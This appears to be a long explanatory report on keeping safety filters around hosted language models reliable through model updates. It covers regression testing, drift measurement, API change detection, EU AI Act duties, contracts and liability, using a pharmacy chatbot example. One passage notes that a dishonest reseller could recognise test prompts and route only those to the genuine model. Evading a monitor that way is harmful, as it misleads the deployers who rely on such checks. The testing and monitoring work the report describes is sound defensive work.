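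The incident also affected customers who had never installed the malicious version. PyPI quarantined the whole package, so for a time Guardrails AI sent users to GitHub for a clean copy. The company cancelled all customers' keys for its Guardrails Hub on May 13. CIRCL's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6*, a copy of the company's security notice, warns of interruptions for anyone who had not replaced their keys by 2 p.m. Pacific time, less than two days after the attack.

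Version pinning would have protected a deployer from both malicious releases. It also delays security fixes, so someone has to review new versions and install the good ones.

### When the judge is someone else's model

UiPath's *September 2026* (2026) introduces a wrapper for the automation company's agents that uses a general-purpose model as a judge. Customers write the judge's instructions in plain language. Each check calls a language model, which costs extra. If the model's developer updates it, the same instructions can produce different verdicts.

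The judge model also has a retirement date. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the model's retirement, and the model stops accepting ordinary requests after its shutdown date. *Deprecation notice*, a post on the company's forum, quotes an email in which OpenAI said it planned to retire a group of older models over three to six months, and lists the first shutdowns for July 23, 2026.

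In October 2026, a user of the OpenAI Developer Community complained that OpenAI would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a "mini" model on January 14, 2027 without giving the required notice. If the "mini" model is GPT-4.1 mini, deployers will lose the model that was the fastest judge when OpenAI tested its jailbreak check.

The recommended replacement can change before the shutdown too. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company recommended gpt-image-2 when it announced in June 2026 that it would retire one of its image models, but it now recommends two versions of gpt-image-2.6. A deployer could have the same problem with a model that judges text. If the pharmacy had already tested the first replacement and set a new threshold, it would have to decide whether to start again.

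Using the same builder for the judge and the underlying model can make this harder, because the builder may retire both at around the same time. The pharmacy would then have to test a new judge on replies from a new model, with no familiar judge or replies to help it tell whether the replies had become more dangerous or the judge had become stricter.

OpenAI emails affected customers before it retires a model. But if a wrapper's supplier calls the judge through its own account, the supplier gets the email. The pharmacy will find out in advance only if the supplier tells it.

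## How can a deployer catch a breaking change?

A deployer can't count on hearing about every change from the model builder or the wrapper's supplier, so it has to test for changes itself. The basic routine has six steps:

1. Record the version of every part of the system.
2. Pin every version that the suppliers allow.
3. Keep a regression set, a stored collection of harmless and harmful test cases.
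4. Rerun the set on the filter alone and on the whole system, both after known changes and on a schedule.
5. Run a new version alongside the old one before customers see its replies.
6. Release the new version, go back to the old one, or switch to another model.

This routine is good at finding large changes. Finding small ones takes more test cases than many teams keep.

### Recording and pinning versions

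For each test run, the pharmacy would store the date, the model and filter versions, the threshold, and its own instructions to the model. It should store both the model name it requested and the one the API returns, because a mismatch between them exposed Google's Gemini redirect in 2025.

The record should include the instructions because editing them can do as much damage as switching to a new model. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, had Qwen 2.5 answer 30 questions from supplied documents, with citations. At first 26 answers met the requirements, but only 9 did after Commey added some general rules to the prompt. A pharmacy that made a similar edit without recording it might blame the model builder.

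Pinning lets a deployer change one part at a time. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends trying a new model with the old prompts first and editing the prompts only when the results are stable. The same advice applies to filters. If the pharmacy upgrades its model and its filter on the same day and more harmful replies get through, it won't know which upgrade to reverse.

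### Choosing the test cases

Each case in the regression set needs an expected outcome, such as allow, block or escalate. The pharmacy's harmless cases would include routine questions about opening hours and alarming but legitimate ones about overdoses. Badagi and colleagues suggest three other kinds of case: borderline requests, attacks, and requests that the system handled badly until someone fixed the prompt. Such a fix may stop working when a new model responds to the prompt differently. Badagi and colleagues also recommend adding a case after every incident.

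Deployers can make more test cases by rewriting old ones in ways that shouldn't change the verdict, such as by adding spelling mistakes. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that does this for text classifiers. Its developers compared four versions of a classifier in 81 tests and found 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. A new version could be better overall and still fail more often on the rewritten text.

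A test set that never changes becomes less informative because developers gradually tune the system to pass it. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for evaluating deployed language models, therefore recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. The fresh set is especially important for guard models, since Qwen3Guard did far worse on newly written prompts than on public ones.

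### Testing the filter and the whole system

To test the filter alone, the pharmacy would give it stored messages and stored replies. This is quick, and Red Hat's test of a small classifier took just under three minutes on a laptop. To test the whole system, the pharmacy would send the stored questions through the filter, the model and its own software, and judge what a customer would see. Comparing the two results helps locate a problem.

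| Filter alone, on stored text | Whole system, with new replies | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Same as before | Nowhere yet |
| Different | Same as before | The filter; the model may be making up for its mistakes |
| Same as before | Different | The model, the builder's own filters, or the pharmacy's software |
| Different | Different | The filter first, then the rest |

Zhou's *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (2026) draws on work with an assistant for clinical researchers. It divides an LLM system into three layers: the guardrails, the code that manages calls to the model, and the surrounding application. Testing the guardrails won't reveal a fault in the application, such as a failure to recognise Fable 5's empty refusals.

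A system can also be unsafe even when each part tests well. Abbas and colleagues point out that a checker with a high average score can still miss the few errors that lead to irreversible actions. Tests of agents have to include their tool calls. In an example from Badagi and colleagues, a model update changes how an agent interprets relative dates, so it starts sending the wrong dates to a tool. A pharmacy agent with this fault might look up the wrong month's prescriptions without producing an error message.

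### Counting the outcomes that changed

Suppose the pharmacy's old system blocks 200 of 1,000 test cases, and so does the new one. The block rate is unchanged at 20%. But the new system blocks 15 cases that the old one allowed, and allows 15 that the old one blocked. Abbas and colleagues define a drift statistic that detects this:

drift = cases whose outcome differs between versions / all cases

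Here the share of decisions that changed is (15 + 15) / 1,000, or 3%. Someone has to read the 30 changed cases to find out whether the update was good or bad. If the 15 newly allowed cases are harmful and the 15 newly blocked ones are harmless, the system has become worse in both respects, and if it is the other way round, the system has improved.

The statistic also measures only changes in the type of outcome. If the chatbot answers a question about ibuprofen both times but gives a different dose the second time, the drift for that case is zero. Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring the correctness of answers separately.

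Many individual answers can get worse even when a model improves on average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compares five pairs of open-weight models on 164 programming problems. The newer model solved more problems in every pair, yet it failed between 10% and 25% of the ones its predecessor had solved. The newer model's confidence did not reliably predict these failures, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.80 in one pair to 0.42, worse than guessing, in another. The study tested programming rather than safety, but the result is a good reason to rerun old cases instead of trusting a better average.

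Some drift also happens without an update. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Even at temperature 0, the least random setting, between 5% and 12% of prompts got different outcomes with different seeds. At temperature 1, the range was 13% to 24%. The language model that judged the replies caused some of these differences.

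Going by Larsen's averages for Llama 3.1 8B, two identical runs would disagree on roughly 2% to 3% of the harmful prompts at temperature 0 and about 10% to 15% at temperature 1. A drift of 3% could therefore appear even if the model hasn't changed. The pharmacy should first run the old version twice to measure how much its results vary, then check whether the new version's drift is clearly larger.

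Running each case several times also helps. Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. At temperature 1, a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from repeated runs only 90% of the time.

### How many test cases are enough?

Commey recommends a set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change, with at least 100 for an early version of an application. A set this size is large enough to show that a filter has stopped working, but too small to measure a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the pharmacy would expect one flag from 100 harmless prompts, but could easily get none or three.

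A deployer that runs 1,000 harmless prompts through a wrapper with a 1% false-positive rate would expect 10 flags. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so 13 flags could easily be chance. If the rate were still 1%, only about one test in 300 would produce 20 or more flags, so a count that high suggests the rate has risen.

This calculation applies to a fresh sample of prompts. When the pharmacy reruns an ordinary input classifier on the same stored prompts, it should get the same 10 flags, so even one different verdict suggests that the filter has changed.

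A filter that misses none of 300 harmful test cases could still have a miss rate of up to about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which for 300 cases falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. At a 1% miss rate, the filter would miss 10 of the pharmacy's 1,000 harmful requests a day.

| Harmful cases | Highest plausible miss rate if the filter misses none | Misses to expect if it catches 90%, with standard deviation |
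|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5 ± 2 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10 ± 3 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30 ± 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 100 ± 9 |

The last column is closer to what most deployers will see, since few filters catch everything. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 80%, misses in a set of 300 would rise from about 30 to about 60, and the pharmacy would almost certainly notice. A fall to 87% would add only about nine misses, which could happen by chance.

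All these figures assume that the cases are a fair sample of what the system will face, and 300 versions of the same jailbreak are closer to one case than to 300 independent ones.

### Running two versions side by side

Before releasing a new model, the pharmacy could send it copies of 10,000 requests a day, 1% of the daily total of one million. Customers would still get the old model's replies, while the wrapper checked the replies from both models. The new model must not be able to place real orders during this period, and the copied messages need the same privacy protection as the originals.

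A parallel run gives a good estimate of false positives. If the false-positive rate is 1%, the wrapper should flag about 100 of the copied harmless requests each day, give or take 10. But if one request in 1,000 is harmful, the copy will contain only about 10 a day, so the pharmacy still needs its regression set to estimate how many harmful requests the wrapper misses.

### Deciding whether to release

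In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that deployers decide what counts as a failure before they see the test results. In their framework, a "production contract" sets measurable requirements for the model's behaviour. A regression set groups the tests by risk, so that a good result in one group can't hide a bad one in another. A "compatibility gate" then compares each group's results with its requirement and blocks adoption until someone has reviewed any violation.

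Their example is an assistant that writes software. It must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, follow the required output format every time, and produce no security violations. A pharmacy might write these requirements instead:

| Risk group | Requirement | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Doses for children under six | The chatbot gives no dose and refers the parent to a pharmacist | Any failure in 300 cases blocks the release |
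| Ordinary medicine questions | The wrapper lets the question and answer through | 20 or more flags in 1,000 cases lead to a review |
| Refusals | The customer sees a message with the pharmacy's phone number | Any blank reply blocks the release |

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6. They ran 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output three to five times each. Code for authentication and databases stayed fairly stable across the models, but tasks that required JSON, a standard data format, often broke. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. A deployer's software might not be able to read either reply.

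The trial is too small to show how well the gate works. Groups averaged about eight prompts, so one failed prompt lowers a group's pass rate by around 12 percentage points. The trial therefore could not have checked a 95% requirement. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. They tested only the models' answers, with no outside safety filter.

In their most striking result, Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they say suggests a silent change to Anthropic's infrastructure. This is weak evidence because they used Claude's website, which doesn't show exact versions or let users control the randomness, and some of their other prompts passed in one run and failed in another.

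Suppose Sonnet 4's code fails the encoding test one time in ten on both days. Five runs on the first day would all pass 59% of the time, and at least one of five runs on the second day would fail 41% of the time. Both would happen 24% of the time without any update. With 25 prompts to watch, this coincidence would not be surprising. Fifty runs on each day would have given a much clearer answer.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a somewhat longer trial, covering more than 20 internal releases over four weeks. The gate stopped a version that handled citations badly, and no version that passed it triggered a rollback in later runs. But those runs used the gate's own criteria, so they could not reveal problems that the criteria didn't cover.

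If a version fails the gate, the pharmacy can keep the old one while it investigates. When the fault is in the filter, the pharmacy can restore the previous filter or choose a new threshold. A deployer with an activation probe may only need to reset the probe's threshold. If the builder has already replaced the old model, the pharmacy has to switch to another model it has tested, add a stricter rule, or turn off the affected feature.

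### Is the API still serving the same model?

Running the full regression set every hour would be expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper tests that check only whether a model's answers have changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) set out the basic method of collecting two samples of answers and testing whether they could plausibly come from the same distribution.

Suppose a model has to choose between blue and green. Last month it chose blue in 700 of 1,000 answers, but today it chose blue in only 20 of 50, when about 35 would be normal. If nothing has changed, the probability of a difference this large is less than 1 in 100,000, according to a standard chi-squared test.

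In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use five questions of this kind to check resellers that pass requests on to other companies' models. They ask each question 50 times, compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers to that question, and combine the five results. In tests with 16 recent models, the method clearly separated nearly every pair, including models from the same family. One check of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they calculated.

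If the pharmacy stored answers from its own model today, it could use the same method to look for later changes. But at the usual 5% significance level, about one check in 20 raises a false alarm, so a daily check would produce about 18 a year.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces this problem by accumulating evidence over many checks before reporting a change. Each check uses 800 short requests. In controlled tests, the system detected a new model version, lower numerical precision or different serving software at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

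Another method needs far fewer requests. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin with either of two words. At temperature 0, even a tiny change to the model can tip it towards one of them. They sent about five such prompts, three times each, to 53 hosted models every day for 23 days, and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Hourly checks would cost $0.52 per hosted model per year on average, although these were cheap models and the method doesn't work on every model.

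Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models, most of them hourly for weeks or months, and compared the log probabilities over time. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in hosted open-weight models, and none in the 19 OpenAI models they tracked. A deployer with its own trusted copy of an open-weight model can also compare the host's answers with that copy's, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes.

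None of these tests can identify the cause of a change on its own. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the hosting company Parasail, which explained that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. But when the log-probability researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

Changes to the settings can also look like a new model. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed its instructions, temperature or output format. The larger changes raised an alarm in every check of GPT-6 Sol, and small ones did so in up to 31% of checks of Claude Sonnet 5.5. A pharmacy that edits its own instructions must therefore keep the test's settings fixed so that its edits don't trigger an alarm.

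These tests can also miss the change that matters most to a wrapper. Choosing a colour or replying to "x" is harmless, so they would probably not detect a change to only the builder's filter for questions about poisons. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the right model. The tests work best alongside regular tests with harmful prompts, as a cheap way for the pharmacy to know when to rerun its regression set.

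### Gaps between tests, lost versions and cost

A hosted model can change a minute after it passes a test. If such a change lowers the pharmacy's detection rate from 90% to 70%, the wrapper will miss an extra 200 harmful requests a day, or up to 1,400 between weekly tests. Badagi and colleagues recommend testing at least daily, and again whenever the model or a prompt changes. They also advise watching for gradual declines, such as a score that falls by more than 5% in a week.

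Going back to an old version isn't always possible. Badagi and colleagues say that builders retire hosted models within 12 to 18 months of general release, and after a silent update there may be no old version to request. The pharmacy should save a set of the model's replies while it can, to compare with later ones. It also needs a second model that has already passed the same tests with the same wrapper.

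Frequent testing can be expensive. Commey estimates that 1,000 evaluations cost roughly $10 to $50 with a language model as judge and at least $1,000 with people. If the pharmacy runs 1,300 cases three times each, it has 3,900 replies to evaluate. A language model would cost about $39 to $195 per test, or roughly $14,000 to $71,000 a year if the pharmacy tested daily. People would cost at least $3,900 per test. The pharmacy would also pay to generate the replies, and would have to pin the judge model to one version so that its standards didn't change during the comparison.

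Chauvin and colleagues describe a public monitoring project with a much smaller bill, which ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A pharmacy chain can afford more, but it can save money by running the filter-only test and a small sample of whole-system cases every day, and the full set only after an alarm or a planned upgrade. Its staff could then read only the cases whose outcome changed, which would be 39 if 3% of 1,300 changed.

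## What must each company do by law and contract?

EU law does not require a safety wrapper around an ordinary customer-service chatbot. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires the pharmacy to tell customers they are talking to a machine, but lets the company choose its safeguards unless the chatbot counts as "high-risk". The rules for high-risk systems also cover filters and their suppliers, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. For now, the pharmacy must rely on its contracts for most of what it can demand from its suppliers.

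### What the Act calls each company

The EU AI Act divides most duties between "providers" and "deployers". According to *Article 3* on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help site for the law, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal purposes. A general-purpose model, such as Gemini, Claude or GPT, can do many different tasks and fit into many products.

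According to the AI Act Service Desk's FAQ, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A pharmacy that connects Gemini to a filter and a chat window, and puts its own name on the result, is therefore the provider of an AI system. It is also the deployer, because it uses the system in its business. Engineers would call the pharmacy a deployer in any case. Under the Act, it would be a deployer without also being the provider only if somebody else had supplied the finished system.

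| Company | Role in the Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | It trains the model and supplies it under its own name |
| Pharmacy that assembles its own chatbot | Provider and deployer of an AI system | It combines the parts under its own name, then uses the result |
| Pharmacy that buys a finished chatbot under the seller's brand | Deployer | The seller is the provider |
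| Filter company | Supplier of a tool or component, and probably provider of an AI system if it sells a trained classifier | The Act has no separate role for safety filters |

Adding a wrapper does not make the pharmacy the provider of Google's model, because the model stays the same. Fine-tuning an open-weight model could make the pharmacy a provider. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, says that under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its duties then cover only the modification. Training a model to follow a pharmacy's house rules would rarely change it enough to make the pharmacy a provider.

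### Is the chatbot high-risk?

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes two ways a system can become high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment before sale, as some medical devices do. Or it may have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

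A chatbot that answers questions about refills and opening hours fits neither description. But classification under the Act depends on a system's intended purpose, which the provider's advertising and instructions help to define. If the pharmacy promoted its chatbot as a way to work out a sick child's dose, the chatbot might count as a medical device. If the pharmacy's personnel department began using it to rank job applicants, it would fall under Annex III.

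When the Commission prepared the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would have no requirements under it. But Schnurr points out in a companion paper that general EU product safety rules still require providers outside the high-risk group to inform the authorities if they have reason to believe their AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Which duties apply now?

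The 2026 amendments, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on July 24 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the timetable for high-risk systems. The current dates come from the AI Act Service Desk's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the original dates come from the FAQ.

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models must document them | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
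| People must learn when they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

According to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026), the disclosure duty falls on providers. A pharmacy that built its own chatbot must therefore make sure the notice appears. Authorities have been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

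The postponement affects which existing systems the high-risk rules cover. According to the FAQ, which predates the amendments, a system put on the market before the rules apply falls under them only if someone later modifies it significantly. (Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.) A company could therefore launch a high-risk chatbot in 2027, make no significant changes, and stay outside the rules for some time. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant modification and bring the chatbot under the rules.

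### What must a model builder tell its customers?

Google's duties towards the pharmacy do not depend on whether the chatbot is high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 53* requires builders of general-purpose models to write and update documentation, and to make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Builders can still protect trade secrets.

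The AI Act Service Desk's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and information about the training and testing data. The list does not cover the builder's own safety filters, how long a version will remain available, or advance warning of a change.

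This leaves large gaps for anyone who runs a wrapper. Google redirected Gemini requests in May 2025, before Article 53 applied, but the article would not clearly have prevented this. It requires builders to keep documentation current but doesn't expressly require them to warn customers before giving them a different model. The pharmacy could argue that it can't have a "good understanding" of a model's limitations without knowing what the builder's filters block. The minimum list does not rule out this argument, but the pharmacy would be relying on a general phrase instead of a specific entitlement.

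The filter company may be entitled to even less. Article 53 benefits companies that integrate the model into an AI system, and a company that only checks Gemini's replies does not integrate it. The company would have a better claim if it used Gemini as a judge inside its own product.

Builders of open-weight models can be exempt from this documentation duty. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model freely, and the builder must publish the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, whose failures could do widespread damage.

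### Article 25 and the written agreement

Article 25 deals with companies that change or supply parts of a high-risk system. It is itself one of the high-risk rules, so its duties should begin on the postponed dates. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another company takes over the provider's duties if it

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market,
- substantially modifies such a system, or
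- changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk.

The pharmacy that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants would be an example of the last of these. If it had bought the chatbot from another company, the pharmacy would become the provider of its version, and the other company would have to help it comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* shows the old and new wording side by side. The amendments added three kinds of help: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for purposes such as testing. The original provider does not have to give any help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

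The fourth paragraph matters more for wrappers. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each outside company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. A filter is plainly a tool or component, so its supplier would have to sign one. The Act doesn't fix the terms, and the Commission's AI Office may publish model clauses but doesn't have to.

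Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the agreement requirement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. If the pharmacy built a high-risk system from LLM Guard, which has an MIT licence, and one of Google's open-weight Gemma models, it would need no agreement with LLM Guard's developers. It apparently would need one with Google, even if Gemma's licence and risk level exempted Google from the documentation duty in Article 53. This requirement is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download without contacting its developer.

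Downloadable guard models are harder to classify. Llama Guard can only label text as safe or unsafe, so it probably doesn't count as "general-purpose", but Meta's licence may not qualify as free and open-source. If a company sells an open-source filter as a hosted service, the open-source exception may cover the code but not the service.

### Is a new model or a missing filter a "substantial modification"?

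If a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification, the law treats it as a new system, and its provider must assess it again. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The high-risk requirements include risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

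Schnurr discusses a supplier that replaces the general-purpose model in a recruitment tool with a newer version, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. Whether this change is substantial depends largely on what the original assessment anticipated. He also suggests that official guidance should list changes to safeguards, such as reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and different safety thresholds, among those that can alter a system's risk.

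The Commission has not settled these cases, but Schnurr's criteria suggest some likely answers. The table assumes that the pharmacy's chatbot calculates children's doses and is high-risk.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| A new model version within limits that the pharmacy planned for and tested | Probably not |
| A silent redirect to a model with noticeably worse accuracy | Probably, since nobody planned it and it affects a requirement |
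| Removal of a filter that the original assessment relied on | Very likely |
| A lower threshold, within a range the assessment covered | Probably not |
| A new use in ranking job applicants | Yes, because the purpose has changed |

In the second row, it is unclear who made the change. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to an outsider who modifies the system, but Google would have modified only its model, which is not the system. Schnurr leaves open how the model and system levels relate. The pharmacy would probably remain the provider and have to assess a change it didn't make. High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs that help identify a substantial modification.

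Judging each part separately can miss problems in how they interact. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise an alarm if they get worse afterwards. The second system sets its alarm threshold according to the first one's estimate. The first system's supplier then retrains its model on more recent patients, as its approved plan allows. The estimates improve for elderly patients, but the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. An output filter may likewise become less reliable when the language model it wraps is updated.

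A provider can reduce the uncertainty by describing a wide range of future changes in its first assessment. This takes more work at the start, and a range wide enough to cover any future model would make the assessment meaningless. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, because companies might otherwise avoid improving their systems. He suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments to stop many small updates from adding up to a large one. A new assessment need not repeat everything. The Commission's guide to EU product rules, which the AI Act's approach follows, lets manufacturers skip tests of anything the change did not affect.

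### Where information gets lost

Schnurr's companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), identifies several places where news of such changes might not reach the company that needs it. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, published both papers in June 2026.

One problem is that the pharmacy may have no contract with the model's builder if it reaches the model through a cloud company or another firm's product. It may not know who the builder is, and the builder may not know that its model is being used in a high-risk system. With agents, the connection may last only a moment, when the agent calls a web service that nobody chose in advance.

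Companies also don't know what to ask for. A customer can request details of a limitation it has noticed but not of an update it has never heard of. Schnurr therefore distinguishes "pull", where the customer requests information, from "push", where the supplier sends it unprompted, and considers push better suited to updates.

The provider of a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls, but a company that uses a model through an API typically can't see the builder's logs. After a serious incident, the Act requires the provider to investigate and to cooperate with the authorities. It doesn't require suppliers to help with the investigation beyond what their written agreement includes.

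Schnurr makes five main recommendations:

1. Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system should have duties under the fourth paragraph of Article 25. Suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses, unless their conduct shows that they knew of such a use and accepted it.
2. Information should pass along the chain of existing contracts, and official guidance should help suppliers tell legitimate requests from excessive ones.
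3. Contracts should divide up the duties and settle in advance what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide something.
4. The channel should match the sensitivity of the information. Suppliers could publish general facts, share test results in confidence, and show the most sensitive material only to an authority or a trusted third party.
5. The AI Office should issue guidance, based on real cases, on what information each high-risk requirement calls for.

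Passing information along the chain would suit a pharmacy whose filter uses another company's model as a judge. The pharmacy can't contact every builder behind its suppliers, but it can require the filter company to forward any notice it receives that a model is being retired. If one company fails to forward a notice, the companies after it won't receive it. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 largely doesn't cover what suppliers owe each other further up the chain, so forwarding would depend on each supplier's own contracts.

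The first recommendation is more debatable. It would spare a web service from negotiating with strangers, but it would also let a model builder avoid most of these duties by adding a sentence to its terms of use, as long as it didn't market the model for high-risk work. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, and Microsoft sells both models and filters, so it would benefit from a narrow reading. CERRE states that its members bear no responsibility for the papers, and Schnurr does not excuse suppliers entirely. He warns that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when it matters most.

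### Rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so duties come from general consumer law and narrower statutes. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Section 5 doesn't require a filter, but a pharmacy that kept advertising a safety check after switching it off could be deceiving its customers.

Two California laws passed in 2025 treat builders and deployers differently. SB 53 requires builders of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The biggest of these builders must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The reports are public and concern the model, so a customer may learn of a major release but has no right to individual notice. The law is also aimed at harms far larger than a wrong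 dose of ibuprofen.

SB 243 instead applies to whoever offers the public a "companion chatbot", one that can sustain a human-like relationship with its users. The operator must maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, no matter who built the model. If an update weakened the protocol, the operator would still have to fix it. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover the pharmacy's chatbot.

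These state duties are less settled than the EU's. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Medical devices

Medical device regulators have dealt with changing software for much longer than AI regulators have. Official EU guidance gives manufacturers a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes, and Schnurr recommends it as a pattern for the AI Act.

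In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks and benefits, and how the manufacturer will develop and test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This works well for a company that retrains its own model but badly for one that uses another company's model, because it can't follow its test plan for an update that arrives unannounced.

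Under the FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, a medical device manufacturer remains responsible for the device's continued safety even though it gives up control over how the software develops. A company that put a hosted language model into a medical device would therefore need a pinned version, or a contract that delays changes until the company has tested them. Running an open-weight model on its own servers would be simpler.

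### What the contracts require

A model builder's terms can be stricter for a pharmacy than the AI Act. When a business gives consumers medical guidance, Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy requires a qualified professional to review the guidance before it reaches the customer, and requires the business to disclose that it uses AI. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibit tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

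Neither rule requires a third-party filter, and a filter alone would not satisfy either. A pharmacy with a Claude chatbot could use one to detect the question about a three-year-old's ibuprofen and send it to a pharmacist. If the filter stopped detecting such questions after an update, the pharmacy could unintentionally break its contract with Anthropic.

The builders' promises about changes are narrower. Anthropic's documentation has promised at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model, but that promise doesn't cover a new classifier added under an existing model name, as with Fable 5. Google's notice period for preview models has the same limit.

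Wrapper suppliers may promise even less. OpenAI, for instance, warns users about upgrades to its moderation service but leaves them to adjust their own thresholds. LLM Guard's developers supplied the software under the MIT licence, "as is" and without any warranty, so they owed users neither updates nor notice when they archived the project.

A pharmacy chain is unlikely to persuade Google to rewrite its standard terms. It has a better chance with a smaller filter company that wants its business, and it doesn't need to wait for Article 25 to ask for a written agreement. A useful one would require the supplier to

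- give notice before it changes a classifier, a default threshold or the format of its results,
- keep the old version running long enough for the pharmacy to test the new one,
- forward notices about any outside model that the filter uses, and
- provide its logs after an incident.

The supplier will reasonably want an exception for urgent security fixes. The agreement can allow this but require the supplier to report each fix within about a day of making it, so the pharmacy knows to rerun its tests.

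## Who is liable when a wrapped model causes harm?

Under EU rules that apply from December 9, 2026, an injured customer can probably claim full compensation from the company whose name is on the chatbot, even if the underlying model or the filter was at fault. The model builder and the filter company can be liable too, but their contracts with that company largely decide how much they finally pay. American law is less settled. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of October 25, 2026.

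### One wrong answer

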